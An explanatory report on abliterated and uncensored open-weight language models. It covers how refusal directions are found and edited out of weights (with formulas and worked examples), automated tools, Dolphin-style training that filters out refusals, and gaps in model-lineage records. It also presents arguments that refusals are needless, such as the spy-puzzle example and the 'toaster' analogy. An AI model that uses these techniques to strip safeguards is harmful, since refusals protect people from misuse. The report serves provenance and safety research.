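# Abliterated and uncensored open-weight models as ancestors of later models

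## What makes one open model the ancestor of another?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (weights) anyone may download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight language models, which other people then modify. Most open language models now come from an earlier open model, as Ritch noted in *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely models are related.

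Some of that reworking aims to stop a model from refusing requests, and the result is generally called an uncensored model. People use uncensored models directly, but they also train them further, combine them with other models or compress them to fit on a laptop. Someone who downloads a model for writing fiction may therefore get a descendant of a model whose refusals a stranger removed a year earlier. The steps in between determine whether the removal still has any effect and whether the user can tell from the download page that it happened.

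### Refusals are in the weights

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers of matrices. To produce text, a computer runs the words so far through those matrices and gets a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, appends it and repeats. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compared the weights to knobs and dials in a machine, which is a fair comparison if the machine has billions of knobs and none of them are labeled.

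Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This produces a pretrained base, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction training, the developer then trains the model on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of the model's own replies, until it behaves like an assistant. Safety training uses similar methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Developers often publish both the pretrained base and the finished assistant, as Meta did with Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat, and Alibaba with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

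Refusing a request is therefore a learned behaviour, not the work of a separate filter inside the model file. The weight changes that produce it can be small. When Ritch compared Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B with its pretrained base, the typical weight matrix differed by about 9 percent of its own magnitude. That difference covers everything Alibaba changed after pretraining, including refusals. Safety training also doesn't erase what the model learned earlier, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still retain the relevant chemistry.

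A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to rely on safety training alone. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safety training. That training is stored in the weights, which the new owner can change, and the developer can't see or reverse the change. The same report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

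Abliteration is one of the two main ways to remove a model's refusals. It edits the weights so that the model can no longer add to its internal activations along its refusal direction, a direction along which the activations for refused and answered prompts differ. It needs no new training data, and according to NPR, an automated tool called Heretic can do it in minutes.

An uncensored fine-tune achieves a similar result through training. Someone removes the refusals from a collection of example conversations and trains a model on the rest, as with the Dolphin series.

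NPR put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

### How one model becomes another's parent

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights and someone then trains, compresses or merges them. Having the same architecture is not enough. In this report, a model's "parent" is likewise a model whose weights went directly into making it. Ancestors and descendants are linked by one or more such steps.

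This leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs without using the other's weights. Ritch compared the weights of four such students with those of their teachers and found them as far apart as the weights of unrelated models. A student can still pick up its teacher's behaviour, including a habit of answering everything, but a record of which weights each model was built from will not show this.

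Full fine-tuning is the simplest kind of descent. The maker continues training the parent model on new data, such as a few thousand role-play dialogues, and any of its weights may change. The result is a complete model of the same size as the parent. The training can also change behaviour the maker didn't intend to change, including refusals.

An adapter does a similar job with far fewer trained numbers. The maker freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, the most common type of adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A holds about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The adapter doesn't work without a parent model, and much of the result depends on which parent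 the user loads it onto. Makers can also add sBA to W permanently and publish the result as an ordinary full model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually without any training. In the plainest version the maker averages two models number by number, which requires that they have the same layout and works best when they share an ancestor. Another version uses task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

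τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

The maker can scale τ up or down and add it to another model with the same layout to try to transfer the skill. Some merges only stack layers. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combines layers from a pretrained base and its safety-trained sibling into one model, with no averaging, rescaling or further training. People also merge adapters. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) combines eight that other people had trained for different tasks on the same Mistral model. A merged model generally behaves differently from each of its parents, and nobody can predict the difference from the arithmetic.

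Repackaging converts a model to another file format or compresses it, without new training, and is supposed to leave the model otherwise unchanged. The compression is usually quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, so it can run on a decent laptop instead of needing a powerful graphics card.

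Changing the file format really does just copy the behaviour. Quantization rounds the weights, though, and heavy rounding shows. Ritch used PhyloLM, a method that gives two models the same prompts and measures how far apart their replies are, and got these distances:

| Models compared | Pairs | Distance between replies (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 1 | 0.044 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 32 | 0.219 |
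| Fine-tune and its parent | 59 | 0.249 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 1 | 0.272 |
| Unrelated models from the same lab | 3,807 | 0.779 |
| Original and 3-bit copy | 1 | 0.851 |
| Unrelated models from different labs | 2,625 | 1.159 |

The 8-bit copy is, for practical purposes, the same as the original. The 4-bit copy drifted about as far as a typical fine-tune does, and the 3-bit copy drifted further than the typical distance between two unrelated models from one lab. Each quantization figure comes from only one pair of small models, and rounding probably affects small models more. The prompts also had nothing to do with refusals. It still seems reasonable to treat repackaged copies as the same model when tracing ancestry, though this is only approximate at the lowest bit widths.

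### Who records the family tree

A model hub is a website where people publish models for others to download. Hugging Face is by far the most important for this subject. The chip maker NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company behind it, says the site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Ritch found 3,265,679 models there on November 23, 2026, of which 441,895 were labeled for text generation.

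Each model has its own page, and the text on that page is the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training method and data, and its evaluation results. But Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells uploaders that cards are optional and that they may skip sections.

The structured data at the top of the model card includes a parent field called "base_model". Despite the name, the parent can be any model, not just a pretrained base. It could be an abliterated copy of a merge, for example. The uploader enters one model's identifier, or a list of them for a merge. The hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, unless the uploader specifies this. Visitors can see the parent on the child's page, and can also go from a parent to a list of all its recorded children.

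All of this depends on what the uploader enters in the parent field, or on the uploader's software, which sometimes fills it in automatically. In its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face asks people who publish quantized versions to link them to the original through this field, but does not require it. In 2024 a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed filling in the blank field on someone else's model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the owner accepted, but this fixed only one page out of several million. Ritch points out that nobody verifies the parents that community models list.

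Where uploaders do fill in the field naming a model's parent, the entries form a genealogy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, assembled one from the records of 1.86 million models. One example starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and includes 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Across the dataset, adapters and quantized copies are also much less likely than fine-tunes to have children. Merges turn the tree into a network, because a merged model can have two parents.

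A genealogy like this would be useful for safety if models reliably inherited traits from their ancestors. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a known bias in an ancestor can be used to infer bias in its descendants. It also reports that fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face have a parent listed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, uses links of this kind to find uncensored models on the site. But the descendants of an uncensored model might not inherit its lack of refusals. Someone could train refusal back in, on purpose or by accident, or a merge could restore it from the other parent.

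### A family of four generations

Consider an invented family:

1. Heron is an official model. Its developer gave it safety training, and it refuses harmful requests.
2. Heron-Abliterated is a copy from which a hobbyist has edited out the refusals.
3. Driftwood is a merge. Its maker averaged Heron-Abliterated with Heron-Stories, a fiction-writing fine-tune of the official Heron that still refuses much as Heron does.
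4. Tavernkeeper is a role-play model. Its maker fine-tuned Driftwood on several thousand fantasy dialogues, none of which has anything to do with refusing.

Tavernkeeper's card correctly lists one parent, Driftwood, and the uploader has followed the hub's instructions. What can someone who downloads Tavernkeeper learn from this entry about whether the model refuses requests?

Suppose a tester sends Heron and Heron-Abliterated the same 100 harmful requests. Heron declines 94, answers 4 and produces gibberish for the other 2. Its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, is 94 percent. Its compliance rate, the share it answers, is 4 percent. Some papers call the compliance rate the attack success rate. The two rates don't always add up to 100 percent, because some replies, like the gibberish, are neither refusals nor answers. A tester who counts every reply that isn't a refusal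 as an answer would report a compliance rate of 6 percent for Heron. Heron-Abliterated declines 3 requests and answers 95, so its refusal rate is 3 percent and its compliance rate is 95 percent.

Driftwood's refusal rate cannot be inferred from its ancestry. One parent refuses nearly everything on the list and the other almost nothing, and averaging their weights does not necessarily average their refusal rates. Tavernkeeper is a further step removed, and its role-play training may have raised the rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

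The download page doesn't help much. If Driftwood's maker listed both of its parents, a careful user could click from Tavernkeeper to Driftwood's card and notice that one parent has "Abliterated" in its name. If the field is blank or lists only Heron-Stories, the user won't find the abliterated parent, and Tavernkeeper looks like a role-play model from an ordinary family. Even with a complete record, the user would learn only that somebody once removed the refusals, not whether Tavernkeeper now declines 3 of those 100 requests or 90.

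## How does abliteration remove refusals from the weights?

To abliterate a model, an editor measures the average difference between its activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers, then subtracts the part of the weights that produces that difference. This takes no training, so a hobbyist could turn Heron into Heron-Abliterated for very little money.

### Where the method and its name came from

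In the spring of 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues previewed their paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) in a blog post. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as lists of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across such a list, raising some numbers and lowering others by different amounts. Arditi and colleagues concluded that in each of the 13 models a single direction controlled whether the model refused.

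Two experiments support this. In the first, the researchers removed the direction from the models' activations while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused most of these requests, but without the direction they answered most of them. In the second, the researchers added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing them. The direction was therefore sufficient for refusal, and necessary in the practical sense that refusals mostly stopped without it.

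Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B chat model answered about 79 percent. The edited Llama 2 7B chat model answered about 80 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but only about 23 percent with Meta's default system prompt, which includes instructions to be safe. Presumably the edited Llama model could still refuse when instructed to, even though it had mostly stopped refusing without such instructions.

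A Hugging Face user called FailSpy was publishing models edited this way before the full paper came out in June. The page for an early one, failspy's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, credits the blog post for the method and warns that the model might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics. *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3* (2024), a listing by Featherless, a company that hosts open models, dates a later version to May 20, 2024.

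FailSpy made up the word "abliterated" from "ablate" and "obliterated." Researchers use "ablation" to mean removing part of a model to see what changes. The Hugging Face page for a repackaged copy, *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, includes FailSpy's explanation that the new word was meant to distinguish these models from "uncensored" fine-tunes, which people were already making. FailSpy aimed to remove the refusals and leave the rest of Meta's model unchanged.

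Maxime Labonne popularized abliteration with a Hugging Face community article, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, published on June 13, 2024. The article's worked example also used an abliterated model as the parent of another model. Labonne abliterated Daredevil-8B, a merge of Llama 3 models, and the result scored lower than the original on every benchmark Labonne ran. Labonne then trained the abliterated model on pairs of better and worse replies, which recovered most of the loss, though not in mathematics, and published the new model as NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated.

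### What the refusal direction is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers for each token. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, this list has 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h(after) = h(before) + attention output + MLP output

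Here h is the list of numbers for one token. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. Layers only add to h, so at any point it is the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into probabilities for the next token.

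To find a refusal direction, the editor records h at a chosen layer and a token near the end of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. The editor averages these lists over the harmful prompts, averages them over the harmless prompts, and subtracts:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

Dividing r by its length gives d, a direction of length 1. Suppose h had only two numbers instead of 4,096, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and d = (0.6, 0.8).

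Each layer gives a different candidate for d, and most don't work very well. Arditi and colleagues tried the candidates and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Labonne made a similar choice by reading sample replies.

This is a crude way to find out what a model is doing when it refuses, because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harmfulness. If the harmful ones are about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, r also contains some of the difference between hacking and cooking, as Petrov (2026) points out in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a model with 1.7 billion weights, where the difference of means picked up the topics of the questions. That paper studied refusals due to missing knowledge and did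 not test whether they use the same direction as safety refusals.

Safety training also may not create the refusal direction from nothing. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that pretrained base models already refuse a fair number of requests, and that refusal directions taken from the assistants trained from them work on the base models too. Safety training may therefore strengthen something the model learned from ordinary text, which contains many examples of people declining to do things.

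The method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of how refusals change when a model must answer a multiple-choice question, computes a difference of means at each layer, in this case between prompts that the models refused and prompts that they answered. The study uses Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both newer than any of the original 13 models, and includes checks that adding and removing the direction has the expected effect.

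### From a subtraction to an edit of the weights

Once the editor has d, removing it from an activation takes one line:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

The term d·h is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of d and h and adding the results. Because d has length 1, the dot product gives the amount of d in h. Multiplying d by that amount gives the part of h that lies along d, which the formula subtracts from h.

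With d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the steps are:

1. The amount of d in h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. The part of h along d is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
3. Subtracting gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

As a check, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so nothing is left along d. This removes half of what h could express in two dimensions, but in a 4,096-dimensional model it leaves 4,095 dimensions intact, which is largely why an abliterated model can still write a decent email.

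Doing this while the model runs requires software that changes the activations at every layer and token. Someone who wants to publish a model would rather have ordinary weights that behave the same way without that software, which is possible because of how the layers write to the residual stream.

The last step of each attention part and each MLP is to multiply some list x by a weight matrix W and add the product, Wx, to the stream. The editor replaces W with

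W′ = W − ddᵀW

where dᵀ is d written as a row instead of a column. Multiplying the new matrix by x gives

W′x = Wx − d(d·Wx)

This is the earlier formula with Wx in place of h. For any x, the edited matrix adds the same vector to the stream as the original matrix does, minus the part along d.

The editor makes the same change to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies each token's starting list. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, that means two matrices in each of 32 layers plus the starting one, or 65 matrices. The stream is the sum of what these matrices contribute, and none of them now contributes anything along d, so the stream never contains any d. The later layers therefore stop doing what they used to do in response to d, such as starting the reply with an apology. If a model's layers also add fixed numbers to the stream, the editor has to remove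 d from those as well.

This argument doesn't depend on how the attention part works internally. Petrov used a small Qwen 3.5 model in which about three quarters of the layers have a newer kind of attention that needs less computation, and edits of this type still removed refusals.

W′ is still an ordinary matrix, though, so anyone who trains the model further can change its values so that it writes along d again.

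### Partial ablation and the shape of the change

An editor doesn't have to remove all of d. With a factor a between 0 and 1, the edit becomes

W(a) = W − a·ddᵀW

At a = 0 the model is unchanged, and at a = 1 the ablation is complete. In between, each matrix's output along d is 1 − a times what it was. In the example above, a = 0.5 turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), reducing the component along d from 2 to 1.

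Partial ablation should do less damage than full ablation because d carries other things besides refusal. An editor can also use a different factor at each layer. The refusal rate doesn't have to fall in proportion to a. Petrov stopped all ten refusals in a small test by partially editing a single layer, although this edit used several directions at once. A model seems to refuse only when the signal reaches a certain level, so an edit would only have to push the signal below that level. Ten prompts on one small model are weak evidence for this, but a linear relationship between a and the refusal rate would be surprising.

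Partial ablation can also happen by accident. Take any matrix W in Heron and the matching W′ in a fully abliterated copy, and average them:

(W + W′)/2 = W − ½ddᵀW

Merging an abliterated model with its own parent in equal parts produces exactly a half-strength abliteration.

The change to each matrix is also unusually simple, because each column changes by a multiple of d. Suppose W has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3), and d is again (0.6, 0.8). The edited matrix has the columns (0.8, −0.6) and (−1.44, 1.08). Subtracting these from the original columns gives (1.2, 1.6) and (1.44, 1.92), which are 2 times d and 2.4 times d.

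For a matrix of any size, every column of the change is likewise a multiple of d, because ddᵀW is the column d multiplied by the row dᵀW. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one, the lowest rank a matrix can have without being all zeros. Partial ablation only scales the change, so the rank stays at one.

A rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns may alter nearly all of its 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough to describe the whole change, 4,096 for d and 4,096 for the row. Someone who already has the original weights needs only d, because the row follows from d and W. The change also fits in an adapter whose matrix B has one column and whose matrix A has one row. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't normally produce rank-one changes, and certainly not with the same d in dozens of matrices.

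Saving the edited weights rounds them slightly, so their difference from the original weights is only approximately rank one. An editor may also remove a different direction in each layer, or several in the same layer. Removing k directions changes each matrix by a matrix of rank at most k, which is still tiny next to 4,096.

### Is there really only one direction?

Several researchers have disputed the claim that refusal runs along a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of how well safety training works across languages, describes two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with an optimizer instead of taking a difference of means, and found cones that each contain infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. A trick that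 stops the model from refusing can leave the recognition intact. If abliteration does the same, that might explain FailSpy's warning that an abliterated model may still lecture its user. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) makes a milder claim, that refusal occupies a region of many closely related directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed challenge. Arditi and colleagues had tested refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues also tested noncompliance with questions that leave out something essential or have no definite answer, requests for things the model can't do, such as drawing, and prompts that treat the model as a person with a body and a past. They sorted prompts into 11 kinds and computed a direction for each kind in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

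They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, typical pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for core safety requests and for incomplete questions had a similarity of 0.13. Chance can't explain these gaps, because two directions computed from different prompts of the same kind usually had a similarity of 0.95 or higher.

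So the directions are different, but a similarity of 0.5 is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions would nearly always have a similarity close to 0. Some of the overlap arises because ten of the 11 directions were calculated by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. The rest suggests that the different kinds of refusal have something in common.

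Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the running models, as Arditi and colleagues had done. In Gemma, a strong enough push along any of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92 percent of harmful requests and at least 93 percent of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Pushing along the direction for treating the model as a person produced refusals based on Gemma's limits as a machine, while the one for professional advice produced objections about safety or ethics. They compare this to a single control knob with different styles of refusing. In at least one exception, the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen's refusal rate where it had started, at about half.

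For abliteration, removal matters more than addition. Joad and colleagues removed one direction, derived from safety prompts, and tested Gemma on requests that it had always refused before:

- On the safety-related kinds, it now refused between 0 and 15 percent.
- On the other kinds, it now refused between 34 and 45 percent.

These numbers give some support to both sides. One direction clearly doesn't account for everything, since over a third of the refusals for other reasons survived its removal. But more than half of those refusals disappeared, which the geometry alone wouldn't predict. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves the other with 87 percent of its length. The part they share must therefore contribute much more to refusal than its size suggests.

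Joad and colleagues also removed each of the 11 directions in turn and tested the models on a mixture of all the kinds of request. In Gemma, removing any one direction turned at most about 14 percent of refusals into answers, and most removals turned fewer than 5 percent. They read this as evidence that narrow directions transfer poorly. They may be right, but a bad estimate of a good direction would give the same result. Removing even the direction for core safety requests turned only about 2 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing another direction, computed from a different selection of prompts in the same collection, turned 76 percent. In Qwen, repeating one recipe with different random samples of prompts turned between 17 and 64 percent of refusals. Because results vary this much with the choice of prompts, a failed removal is weak evidence that the refusals depend on some other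 direction.

The best single direction they found for each model did much better:

| Model | Safety and policy refusals removed | Refusals of unclear or impossible requests removed | All refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 41% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 52% | 70% |

The Llama row is the least certain because its test requests appear to be ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them before the edit.

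Joad and colleagues looked for the common part with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations down into thousands of simpler features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each feature was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. In every layer they checked, any two kinds of refusal shared more than 700 of their top 1,000 features. The remaining features tended to correspond to a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

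Together, the experiments support a weaker version of the original claim. One well-chosen direction controls most of how a model refuses harmful requests, which is enough for abliteration to work, but a single direction doesn't describe everything a model does when it declines. The evidence against the single-direction account comes mostly from small models. Joad and colleagues don't claim that their results hold for models with 70 billion weights or more, a size that Arditi and colleagues did include in their experiments.

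An abliterated model may still reply that it can't see a photo nobody attached, which is a good answer. A test that counts every "I can't" as a refusal would overstate the refusal rate and make the edit look less complete than it is.

### Tools that make the edit

In 2024, someone abliterating a model had to adapt a research notebook, choose a layer and read through sample replies. Since late 2025, automated tools such as Heretic have made this routine, and the user doesn't need to understand the residual stream. Broadly, a tool computes the candidate directions, tries many combinations of layers and strengths, and scores each edited model on how often it still refuses and how far its next-word probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from the original's. It then keeps a combination that does well on both.

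A consumer graphics card is enough to abliterate a model, according to the security company Alice (2026), which also cites a 2025 comparison by Young of four abliteration tools on 16 models. The tools don't all make the same edit. One may remove a single direction completely from every layer, while another partially removes several directions and leaves some layers unchanged. Both resulting models can have "abliterated" in their names, so a user can't tell from the name how many directions were removed or how much of each is left.

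## How are Dolphin and similar models trained not to refuse?

About a year before abliteration was in use, people were making uncensored models by training them on conversations that contained no refusals. Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin series, explained the method in his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*.

### Deleting the refusals

At the time, developers usually made an open assistant by training a pretrained base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, on thousands of questions with answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new model learned when to refuse and how to word it, which Hartford compared to a big brother teaching a little brother.

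Some of these refusals were silly. Hartford gives an example from the training data for WizardLM, one of the assistants made this way. The user asks the assistant to play a spy who must hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The assistant declines to help with espionage, so a model trained on this example learns to refuse a word puzzle.

Hartford's recipe has three steps:

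1. Take the instruction data behind an existing assistant.
2. Delete as many refusals and biased answers as possible.
3. Train the same pretrained base on the rest, in the same way as the original.

For WizardLM, Hartford adapted a filtering script that others had written for Vicuna, a similar assistant. The dataset's name gives its size as 70,000 examples, but the post doesn't give the number that the script removed. The filtered version's name ends in "unfiltered." Training the smallest model took about 26 hours on a rented server. The page for a larger one, Quixi AI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, describes the deleted answers as containing "alignment / moralizing."

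Refusals are fairly easy to find because they tend to repeat the same few phrases. Biased answers are much harder to find, and Hartford's post doesn't define them. One reader asked in the comments how a filter could remove bias without adding the bias of whoever wrote it.

The remaining data consists of a very large number of requests, each followed by an answer. Training on it teaches the model to answer, even though none of the data instructs it to help with harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* distinguishes this from training on toxic data, where the examples contain harmful content. Both kinds of training can produce an uncensored model, but only toxic data gives the model practice at writing harmful material.

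### Why Hartford wanted uncensored models

Hartford agreed that a public chatbot should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. The argument was that uncensored models should exist as well, for four reasons:

- ChatGPT's values reflect American popular culture and progressive politics, and people with other values should be able to have their own models.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and being curious about something dangerous isn't a crime.
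- A model running on someone's own computer should do what the owner wants, as a toaster does.
- Anyone who wants to give a model different values needs to start with one that follows instructions but has no values trained in. Hartford called this "composable alignment."

The spy puzzle is decent evidence for the second reason, but the third reason is weaker. *GPT-4's rebuttal to uncensored models*, a reply written by GPT-4 that Hartford published, objects that AI can affect society in ways that a toaster can't. Hartford's post also compares models to knives and lighters, which can hurt other people, so the disagreement is about how much harm an uncensored model could do.

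The fourth reason matters most for ancestry because it shows that Hartford intended from the start for people to build other models from these ones. According to its page, WizardLM 13B Uncensored was likewise meant to let people add alignment "of any sort" separately. But Hartford went too far in claiming that composable alignment has to start with an unaligned model. Several later Dolphin models started from assistants that already refused requests, and further training still changed their behaviour.

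### Refusals never learned and refusals overwritten

The Dolphin series applied Hartford's recipe to many parent models. In the card for the 2024 model *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b*, Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes write that the training data came partly from GPT-4 and that they filtered it "to remove alignment and bias." Hartford and Fernandes describe the filtering in the same words in *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*. Neither card gives the number of deleted answers.

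The result depends heavily on the parent model. A pretrained base model has had no safety training, so a Dolphin model made from one is never trained to refuse. An instruction-tuned parent has usually been trained to refuse, and the Dolphin training then has to overwrite that behavior.

A model card doesn't always make clear which kind of parent the model had, because people who fine-tune models often call any parent the "base model." Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, in *Dolphin 2.9.2 Phi 3 Medium (Abliterated)*, use the term for a parent that Microsoft had already trained to follow instructions. The team, which now publishes as Dolphin, also calls the parent of Dolphin 2.2 70B the "StellarBright base model," so that parent's type is uncertain.

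Other cards are clearer about the parent model. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* (2024) and *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B*, and Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, all started from pretrained bases. For its 2025 models, Dolphin mostly chose parents that already refused some requests. The table also includes two more recent models, *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, described in Iambackup's copy of its card, and Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*.

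| Release | Direct parent | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8B and 70B | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Pretrained base |
| Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B | Qwen2 72B | Pretrained base |
| Dolphin 2.9.2 Phi 3 Medium | Phi-3-Medium-Instruct-4k | Instruction-tuned |
| Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained base |
| Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | Instruction-tuned |
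| Dolphin X1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned |
| Dolphin X1 405B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B | Instruction-tuned |
| Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano | Trinity Nano | Probably instruction-tuned |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition | Uncensored model |

The Phi 3 version of Dolphin shows why it matters whether the parent is a pretrained base or an instruction-tuned model. Microsoft had released only the instruction-tuned version of Phi 3 Medium, so Dolphin had to start from that. Hartford and colleagues reported that the usual Dolphin training left the model "not entirely cleaned of refusals." FailSpy then abliterated it.

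This failure makes sense because deleting a refusal from the data also deletes the request that prompted it. The filtered data therefore contains few of the requests that the parent model refuses, and training on that data does little to change how the model responds to those requests. This gap matters much less with a pretrained base model, which has not been trained to refuse.

For its later X1 models, Dolphin added training aimed directly at refusals. The largest, X1 405B, started from Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute for AI had trained as an assistant, partly on safety data. Dolphin reports in a blog post that the model answered around 60 percent of harmful requests after training on example replies. Dolphin then trained it on replies marked as desirable or undesirable, and it then answered every request in RefusalBench, a test from the AI company Nous Research.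 The two figures may come from different tests, so the second stage might not account for the whole improvement. Still, Dolphin concluded that example replies alone were not enough.

Featherless dates the smaller X1 8B to October 2025 in *Dolphin X1 8B*. The model answered 95.96 percent of 4,500 commonly refused prompts. X1 Trinity Nano was the first Dolphin trained entirely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. It answered all the requests in Dolphin's test. Its parent was probably the model listed in the results as Trinity 6B Preview, which already answered 77 percent, so training had fewer refusals to remove than in most models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B answered under 5 percent on the same test.

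These X1 models stretch the term "uncensored fine-tune," since Dolphin did more than remove refusals from ordinary training data.

It is more accurate to say that these models skipped safety training than that they never learned to refuse. Kissane and colleagues found that pretrained base models already refuse some requests. One of the smaller Dolphin 3.0 models refused 18 of 100 test requests, according to *Heretic-Dolphin3.0-Qwen2.5-1.5B* (2026), Featherless' listing for an abliterated copy of the model. The refusals could have come from pretraining or from answers that the filter missed. For example, the training data for the 8-billion-weight Dolphin 3.0 included the Tulu 3 collection, and Tulu's own training included safety examples.

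### The Venice edition and its successor

Venice.ai sells access to AI models and advertises its privacy. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the people who make and distribute such models, Venice.ai commissioned Dolphin's creator to produce Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025) dates the model to June 12, 2025.

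The parent was an instruction-tuned model with 24 billion weights from the French company Mistral. 10a Labs reports that the makers combined fine-tuning with "orthogonalization," another name for the kind of weight edit that abliteration uses. Dolphin's card for the resulting model describes a collaboration to make the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B but doesn't mention the edit. Someone who read only the card would probably assume the model was an ordinary fine-tune.

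The Venice edition reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests, compared with 71 percent for Claude and 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, an announcement by OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. OpenRouter doesn't specify which version of Claude was tested or what the requests were.

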